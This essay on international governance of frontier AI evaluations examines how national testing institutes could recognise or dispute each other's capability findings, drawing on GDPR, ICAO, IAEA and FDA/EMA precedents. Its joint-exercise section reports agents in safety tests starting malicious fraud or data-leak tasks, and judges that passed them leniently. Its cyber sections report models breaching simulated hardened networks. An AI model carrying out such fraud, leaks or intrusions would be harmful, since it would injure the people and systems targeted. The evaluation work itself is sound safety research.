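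DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) recommends starting mutual recognition with connected products such as radio equipment. This would build on a 1998 agreement that already lets qualified American bodies become EU notified bodies. For AI models with strong cyber abilities, the association asks only that the EU and US compare lessons and develop shared principles on safeguards and on who may use the models for defence. Under this plan, the governments would recognise tests of routers and other connected devices long before tests of frontier models.

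Other arrangements are looser still. The Council of the EU describes work on a network of digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India, whose members would start with technical discussions of issues such as standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the EU's trade agreement with Britain provides for regular cyber dialogues and affirms each side's "right to regulate". The 2024 Seoul Statement, which led to the network of institutes, promised "complementarity and interoperability" but did not define how to achieve them, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes.

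### What an agreement would need

A certificate from one country is useful in another only if both define the threshold the same way, and no shared definition exists for dangerous abilities. The American cyber benchmark is classified, the EU lets developers define their own risk tiers, and Britain has no legal threshold. Anthropic's framework proposes the same computing figure as the AI Act, 10²⁵ operations, as part of the test for which developers the rules should cover. Agreement on that number would settle whom to regulate, but it would not define what counts as too dangerous. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such approaches would help fill the gap if governments adopted them.

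There has been more progress on comparable methods, which countries need to interpret each other's scores. UK AISI publishes methods on Inspect, an open-source testing platform, according to CEPA, a think tank. Newer guidance on AISI's website builds on a NIST publication and advises outside evaluators on elicitation, model settings and scoring criteria. Christoph also points to AEF-1, an industry standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. These documents make tests easier to compare but do not require institutes to run the same ones.

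The receiving country would also need to trust that the other country's evaluator is independent. Most of the proposed safeguards address the developer's influence. Anthropic's framework, for instance, suggests that evaluators disclose funding and shareholdings and that staff wait before joining a company they have tested. None of these safeguards addresses pressure from the evaluator's own government, which would worry a foreign government at least as much.

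Classified tests make the problem harder. If the United States cannot share the data from such a test, another country cannot start with the weakest form of recognition, in which it checks the results for itself. It would have to trust an American certificate or do without the test.

An agreement would also need a clause for suspending recognition if a testing body did poor work or lost its independence. DIGITALEUROPE's plan for cybersecurity includes withdrawal for inadequate performance, but frontier AI has no equivalent because there is no recognition to suspend. The clause should also cover loss of access, such as UK AISI's in September 2026. C's government could use the clause only if it could take over the testing from B at short notice. It would therefore have to keep paying for some evaluators, secure computers and access to the model, which it had hoped to avoid.

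## The view that a joint or international body should rule

Governments that cannot each afford a full testing institute could share one. They would set up or appoint a joint body, give it the staff and access that small institutes struggle to get alone, and agree in advance to act on its rulings. In the invented case, Institutes A, B and C would submit their results to this body, and all three governments would enforce its ruling.

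The main argument for a joint or international body is that harm crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If only the developer's home country decides, people in other countries have no say in whether a model is cleared, and banning it from their own markets does little against attackers abroad.

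A joint body could also correct the home country's bias. A home country that counts only its own shares of a model's benefits, *B*, and damage, *D*, may allow a release that costs the world more than it gains. A body that counted everyone's gains and losses would block the release once *D* exceeded *B*. But this depends on who belongs. If the members together receive 80% of the benefits and suffer 50% of the damage, they will allow the release until

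0.5 × *D* = 0.8 × *B*, or *D* = 1.6 × *B*.

A club of the countries that build AI would keep some of the bias it was meant to remove.

### Certifying countries instead of models

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Each country would set up its own AI regulator. The organisation would then agree minimum standards with these regulators and audit whether each country had written the standards into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to that country.

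One possible standard in the proposal would have countries license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's figure), companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to describe its training procedure, data and hardware to its regulator before creating a model, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed projects. A regulator could therefore act before training ended, when a pause commitment is most useful.

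The design borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground planes, but if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards. The FAA also runs its own assessments of foreign oversight, so the international audit has not replaced national judgement.

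Trade bans often fail because each country would rather leave the burden of imposing them to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, others might follow.

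However, the organisation would never examine the model in dispute. Suppose the home countries of Institutes A and C both hold certificates, but A finds that the model is below the threshold and C finds that it is above. Certification does not determine which finding prevails, and it would help only if the standards required enough elicitation. For example, if they required the computing budget that C used, A's weaker test would not count, and A's government would have to order a new one or risk losing its certificate. Certification can rule out careless findings, but two careful institutes could still disagree.

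The proposal has another advantage for small countries. A government could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its territory, which would save it the cost of building an institute. It would still keep the power to punish those companies.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Other proposals would send international inspectors to the developers. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of national institutes. The institutes would first run evaluations, then develop common safeguards through the AI summits, monitor whether countries complied, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Only countries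 with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield's plan relies on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres and chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would not learn what it was computing.

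These methods can reveal a secret training run but not a dangerous ability. An inspector who confirms that a company used 10²⁶ operations still doesn't know whether the resulting model can break into a network, so the agency would need evaluators as well. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if companies could spread training across many sites.

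Trager and colleagues see political problems with the nuclear model. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would mainly have to inspect the two strongest powers, the United States and China. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto, so either could block action against its own developers.

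The idea still has support. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China. It also warns that international agreements are hard to enforce when relations between the major powers are tense.

### A panel of institutes or a private evaluator

A panel drawn from national institutes could rule on individual models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause their development. The existing Network has no power to rule. In the invented case, the panel could have A's staff repeat C's test with C's tools and budget, on A's secure computers, while observers from B and C watched. The panel would then rule on a single set of results, and the model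 would not have to leave A's country.

This design uses people who already know how to run the tests, but they would work for governments with a stake in the answer, as CAISI's staff do.

Several governments could instead accept the findings of one private evaluator. Trager and colleagues consider making the organisation they propose a non-profit and point to ICANN, which runs the internet's domain name system and was created without a treaty. ICANN has done parts of its job well, though governments that want more influence often criticise its lack of legitimate oversight. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for timber, more than 40 organisations certify forests and wood products, and a single accreditor checks the certifiers. The council's assembly gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members, which makes it harder for timber companies to take control.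 Governments could similarly approve one accreditor and let it choose among several AI testers.

Developers seem to want a less independent body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies plan their own authority, modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. An AI version might get American developers to comply, but a foreign government would have little reason to accept its findings without a say in its rules and appointments.

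### How European data protection authorities settle disputes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets a home authority lead a case without giving it the final say. A company active in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must give reasons and explain the risk the draft poses to people's rights.

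If the lead authority does not accept an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The board settles only the points in dispute and does not run a new investigation. It normally has one month to decide, or two in complex cases. It needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it misses the deadline. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the board's.

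The best-known early case concerned WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta. In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). Ireland circulated its draft in December 2020, but the authorities could not agree on parts of it, so Ireland referred the dispute to the board. On 28 July 2021 the board required Ireland to find further violations and impose substantially higher fines, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. The final fines came to €225 million, at least four and a half times the €30 million to €50 million that the draft had reportedly proposed.

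WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the board's decision. In December 2022 that court refused to hear the case, ruling that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the Irish decision in a national court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overruled the General Court, holding that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision directly because it had left the Irish authority no discretion. The case went back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits, including whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

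The case shows that a joint body can override a home authority that other countries' authorities consider too lenient, though the larger fines could have been a mistake. The board had an easier task than an AI panel would, because it could work from the Irish investigation and argue about what the law required. Institutes that test a model may disagree about what it can do, so an AI panel would need to order new tests.

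Under this procedure, Institute A in the invented case would draft a finding that the model was below the threshold. C would object and send the records of its two successes. If A held to its draft, the panel would decide, and A's government would order any halt to training. This would use the home government's power over the developer without letting that government decide alone. But Ireland had to obey because EU law binds it, and no comparable law would make the United States order an American company to stop.

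A joint decision also takes time. The board's decision came seven months after the Irish draft. A dispute of that length starting when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 would last until April 2027, but the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in mid-November. Stricter deadlines would help, but even the GDPR's formal time limits for objections, a complex dispute and the final decision add up to about four months.

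The home government could protect the public by suspending the model's release or further training while the panel deliberated. The GDPR has a similar provision, which lets a national authority in urgent cases impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. A hold on the model would give every objecting country a brief veto, which a rival could use to slow a competitor down. The panel could guard against this by requiring, before it granted a hold, records of a test in which the model showed a dangerous capability, and by lifting the hold if another institute could not reproduce the result within, say, two weeks.

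### Consent from Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposed something close to a joint body. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed one. The leaders who signed it came from 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when it was published, so it lacked the support of most leading developers' home governments.

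At the following day's Security Council meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) adds that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. China's position sounds the most favourable to a joint body, though endorsing global governance in a speech is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

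Later initiatives left rulings to individual countries. Nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. It cites a G7 meeting on AI in Evian among earlier efforts. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make conflicts between institutes easier to see. But the declaration leaves oversight with "competent national authorities".

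Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to develop the framework.

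Trager and colleagues suggest that a joint body could start with a small group of countries, which would use access to their markets to draw in others. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French president Emmanuel Macron similarly said that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the November declaration. Joint conditions on market access would put more pressure on developers than any one country could, but they could not compel a halt to training. Restricting chips would be more forceful, but Belfield's plan for this builds on existing export controls led by the United States.

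Developers could also agree to accept a joint body's ruling even if their governments do not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, though the US government did not. The companies promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. A developer could also name a joint panel in its pause commitment. The White House could still ask the developer to withhold the model from the panel, as it did with UK AISI.

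A narrower agreement might be more realistic. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council have conflicting interests in AI but share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping small groups from gaining the means to threaten them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Council that countries begin with aims they can all support, such as prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A panel limited to biological risks would leave most cyber disputes unresolved, but the United States and China would be more likely to join it because neither gains from helping a terrorist grow a virus.

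### Secrets and appointments

International evaluators could learn how a developer trains its models, or steal the weights. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators supervise companies. They also cite the belief that less advanced states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear secrets.

The IAEA has some experience with the opposite problem, in which states hold back information that inspectors need. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. To protect those services' sources, it limited access to the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Some governments briefed only the director general and a few selected people. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would help with AI but would not persuade the leading states to share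 everything.

An AI panel could be even more cautious with secret evidence by letting a government use a classified test to argue that a model was dangerous, but never as the sole basis for clearing one. A British or Japanese member would not then have to accept an American assurance of safety without seeing the evidence. A government might invent a secret danger to hold back a foreign rival, so the panel would still need to confirm any classified finding of danger with a test that all its members could examine.

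Whoever appoints the panel may influence its rulings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this tension in the UN's new scientific panel, where governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, balanced by seats for countries without leading developers. Powerful states might refuse to join without reserved seats, but those seats would go to the governments with the most to lose from a halt. Excluding a developer's home country from votes on that developer's models would reduce this conflict of interest but make the country less willing to obey.

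Companies will question a panel's authority too. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports that WhatsApp called the European board an "unelected authority". The Court of Justice gave the company a way to hold the board to account, but establishing that right took more than four years. A panel created by treaty would have no court above it unless its members agreed on one. Without an appeal, a developer that thought a ruling was wrong would probably ask its own government not to enforce the halt.

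## Whether institutes that test the same model reach the same finding

A panel that settled conflicts between national institutes would have little to do if the institutes nearly always agreed. The best public evidence on how often they would agree comes from the Network's joint exercises and from a few models that more than one body has tested.

### The Network and its joint exercises

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and changed its mandate to focus on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Members run tests together, compare methods and publish guidance,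 but they do not certify models or set capability thresholds.

In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore initially measured 89.9% on school mathematics problems and the United States 96.4%, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

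A reading test produced a wider gap, and this time no team had made an error. The test included questions that the passage didn't answer, to see whether the model would invent an answer. The British institute measured a score of 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporean institute 77.5 and the American institute 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The British and American margins of error were below half a point, so chance cannot explain the difference between their scores. If the threshold had been 80, only the American institute would have found the model above it.

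The members chose easy tests because they wanted to study the process. Evaluators have many more choices to make when they test for dangerous abilities, so these gaps are probably at the low end of what to expect when institutes work separately.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025. It aimed to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise also compared human graders with a "judge", a language model that marks another model's answers. Evaluators use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends testing the judge by changing the model used as the judge, the wording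 of its instructions and their language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, although one of the hacking tests ran on code CAISI had written. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which analyses all three exercises, found no later exercise published by the Network.

Half of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger closed model behaved safely in about 46% of these tasks and a smaller open one in about 23%. Two automated judges marked the same runs as the human graders. They disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were more lenient in most languages. Some agents began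 a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed them for partly complying, while some judges passed them. In the extreme case where the judge was more lenient in every disagreement, a 23% disagreement rate would raise a safety score from 46% to 69%.

Human graders did not always agree with one another either. They differed, for instance, on whether certain tasks were malicious at all.

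For the other half, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles called Intercode and Cybench. They gave each model ten attempts per puzzle and then changed one setting at a time. To their surprise, most changes made little difference. Extra instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the number of tokens a model could use produced almost no new successes. The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. (UK AISI's shorter summary gives Model F as the one that declined, but the figures in the full report point to Model E.)

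The choice of puzzles affected the success rate far more than any setting did. With the same basic instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. If one institute had used Intercode and another Cybench, both with a 50% threshold, they would have reached opposite findings even with identical settings.

Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have found the right file anyway, but an institute that does not read its logs could mistake failures caused by its own error for a limit on the model's ability.

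### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement. The UK AI Security Institute records that members agreed a test may measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They also agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Evaluators should also check their logs, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and make their main findings understandable to policymakers.

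Members left open questions such as how much to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model, and how flexible report templates should be. They also have no settled way to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model inside it.

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators who compare models to always score the answers in the same way. But they may vary the prompts and settings from model to model to see each one's best performance. Two institutes can therefore both follow the guidance but elicit different levels of ability from the same model and publish different scores.

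The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents, uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards. This makes it much less useful for thresholds, since evidence about hacking and biological weapons comes largely from agent tests and uplift studies. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute has suggested that evaluators with little money should first ask which results would change someone's decision. If two institutes did this for the same threshold, they would at least be working on the same question.

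### When two institutes test one model

The British and US AI safety institutes first published results on the same unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. The results were called "joint", but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes as saying they ran "separate but complementary tests". They tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way the following month. Separate tests examine more aspects of a model, but when the scores differ, a reader cannot tell whether the institutes disagree about the model or measured different things.

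Public results from 2026 allow better comparisons, mostly on Chinese open-weight models, because CAISI keeps most of its results on American models private, while UK AISI publishes its own. Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion from the institute's short hacking tasks.

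UK AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end, gave a lower estimate. On them, GLM-5.2 performed more like Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The institute gave this result less weight because it had only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the model's best performance, and said its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly.

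The institutes' published figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro look further apart, but they do not conflict because CAISI's covers more subjects. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models. That figure covers mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. UK AISI found the model comparable on short hacking tasks to one released five months earlier. CAISI also found that the model was roughly level with American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but did worse on several tests from CAISI's own suite, which the institute had fixed before seeing any results.

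In July the two institutes produced a joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a British cyber range, and finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. TechInformed reports that in another test, the model never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. A joint report spares regulators from conflicting findings, but it also hides any disagreements the teams resolved before publishing.

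These cases suggest that the British and American institutes agree fairly well when they ask a similar question about a model that is clearly behind the frontier. The cases provide much less evidence about whether the institutes would agree on a model close to a dangerous threshold.

### Noise

Two institutes that ran identical tests would still get somewhat different results, because a model does not behave the same way every time. In the Network's third exercise, Model F had mixed results on 57% of the Intercode puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model E had mixed results on 49%.

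Chance has a large effect on the result when a test consists of ten long runs. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts. A later UK AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three of ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed two or fewer times in 38% of such sets of ten. If two different institutes had published these numbers, the difference would not have been evidence that they disagreed about the model.

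In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version then succeeded in six of ten, which UK AISI treated as a real improvement. It may well be one, since the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about 26% of comparisons.

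The change of version can also complicate comparisons between institutes, because two evaluators could test "Mythos Preview" a few weeks apart and be testing different weights.

Noise matters most close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and two institutes each produce a score with a standard error of five points. If the model's true score is 60%, each institute has about a 2% chance of scoring it below the threshold, and they will disagree in about 4% of cases. If the true score is exactly 50%, they will disagree half the time, however competent they are. More attempts reduce the standard error, but only up to a point. In the Network's hacking tests, Seah and colleagues found that increasing the attempts per puzzle from five to ten reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

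### Method

Institutes that use different methods can reach different findings even if they do more testing. Suppose Institutes A and C use the same 100 hacking tasks, and both say a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least 50% of them. Both count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, but A allows two attempts per task and C allows ten, so the same model could cross the threshold in C's test but not in A's.

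The model finds 20 of the tasks easy and succeeds 90% of the time on each attempt. On another 40 it succeeds 15% of the time. It can never do the remaining 40. With two attempts, A should expect the model to solve

20 × (1 − 0.1²) + 40 × (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 19.8 + 11.1 ≈ 31 tasks.

With ten attempts, C should expect

20 × (1 − 0.1¹⁰) + 40 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 20 + 32.1 ≈ 52 tasks.

A therefore reports 31% and finds the model below the threshold, while C reports 52% and finds it above. Nearly all the difference comes from the 40 tasks that the model can do only occasionally. If both had averaged over all attempts instead of counting a task as solved after one success, their expected score would have been 24%, and the number of attempts would have affected only the precision of the estimate.

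A and C can clear up this disagreement without another test. C's logs record which attempts succeeded, so A can work out what score C would have found with only two attempts. They would then have to decide which score matters, which depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

Time and computing power can have the same effect as extra attempts. UK AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks to compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed it. On the ranges, where models get up to 100 million tokens, the institute expects a larger budget to improve performance further.

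The third joint exercise found almost no benefit from a larger token budget, but it used weaker models, and Model E used many of its extra tokens repeating itself. UK AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from more tokens. If so, an institute with little money will underestimate strong models by more than weak ones, and its results will differ most from a rich institute's on the models that matter most.

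Institutes may also reach different findings because they score results differently. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the solution on the internet. CAISI calls these unintended solutions, and an evaluator might exclude them because they reveal little about the model's own hacking ability. Another might count them as successes because a real attacker can also search the web, which would be defensible if the threshold concerned what an agent with internet access can achieve.

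### Different definitions of the threshold

Evaluators can also agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it is enough to cross a threshold. The most serious threshold that a government institute has publicly addressed is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

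On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results for two models that OpenAI had already rated Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's new cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no built-in route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

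The pattern supports OpenAI's ratings, as the institute concluded, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". But the institute knew OpenAI's conclusion before publishing its own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its finding without knowing the other's.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that results obtained with the safeguards off do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the lack of defenders and a head start from a setup error also limit the results. Chance is not a serious worry, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time. However, more runs under the same conditions would not show how much the missing defenders or the head start contributed.

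Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict UK AISI's. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI had seen the same model break into a hardened network in every completed run.

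Both findings can be right, because the tests used different targets and nobody has defined how much protection makes a target "hardened" or "fully hardened". Irregular also measured evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade, so it could not reveal a weakness in evasion.

This is close to a disagreement about a threshold. An evaluator who read OpenAI's wording strictly could accept all 23 British successes and still object that one simulated network is not "many" real ones. An evaluator who relied on the framework's alternative could count the same runs as strong evidence. They would need a ruling on what the words mean more than they would need additional data.

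### How often institutes would disagree

As of early December 2026, no two government institutes are publicly known to have formally disagreed about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The nearest cases, METR's dispute with Anthropic over automated AI research and the contrast between Irregular and UK AISI, involve private bodies.

The lack of known conflicts is weak evidence that institutes would agree. The British and American institutes do not normally make rulings, they keep much of what they find secret, and they have published few results on the same leading model. Their unpublished reports could already conflict.

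In a better test, several institutes would receive the same version of a model, the same written threshold and the same deadline. Each would use its own methods and submit its finding before seeing the others', so none could adjust its conclusion to match. They would then exchange logs and repeat one another's tests. If an institute got a different answer when it reran its own tests, the likely cause would be noise. If two institutes' results differed until one adopted the other's tools and budget, the difference in methods would be the cause. If they agreed on the scores but still reached different conclusions, they would be interpreting the threshold differently.

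The teams in the Network's 2024 pilot had already discussed registering their plans before an experiment and agreeing how to report negative results. The institutes could start with open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission, but they would eventually need closed models near the frontier. They should include hard cases, because any two competent institutes will agree that a weak model is below the threshold, and a sample full of weak models would make disagreement look rarer than it is.

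One trial would not be enough to show that two institutes reliably agree. Even if they agreed on 20 models out of 20, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 agreements in a row, which is more evaluations than CAISI had completed by May 2026 if its total was not far above 40.

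## Why two regulators with the same evidence decide differently: the FDA and the EMA

AI institutes have published too few conflicting findings for anyone to study why they disagree. Drug regulators have a much longer record. A company that wants to sell a new drug in both the United States and the European Union applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), often with the same clinical trials. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of paired decisions and look for the reasons the agencies sometimes disagree.

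The National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* (2024) describes how the two agencies reach decisions differently. At the FDA, a team of staff reviews the application and may consult an outside advisory committee before the agency decides. At the EMA, experts from member states write an assessment for a committee called the CHMP, which looks for consensus and votes if it finds none. The EMA then makes a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

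### How often they agree

Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the two agencies, compared 107 new drug applications from 2014 to 2016. Paquet reports that the agencies' first decisions on approval matched in 91% of cases, and in 98% after companies had resubmitted or asked for a re-examination. Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that the FDA at first rejected eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight. Only two drugs, ataluren and corifollitropin alfa, ended with opposite decisions, with the EMA approving both and the FDA approving neither.

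Many of the early splits arose because the agencies had seen different evidence. Most of the FDA's later approvals came after the company sent it additional data that the EMA had already seen during its first review. When the agencies did differ, the main reasons were that they drew different conclusions from the same data about whether the drug worked, or that they had reviewed different data. The sample covered a short period and left out some important kinds of biological medicine. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their agencies' cooperation worked, though outsiders can check most of their material because it came from published reviews.

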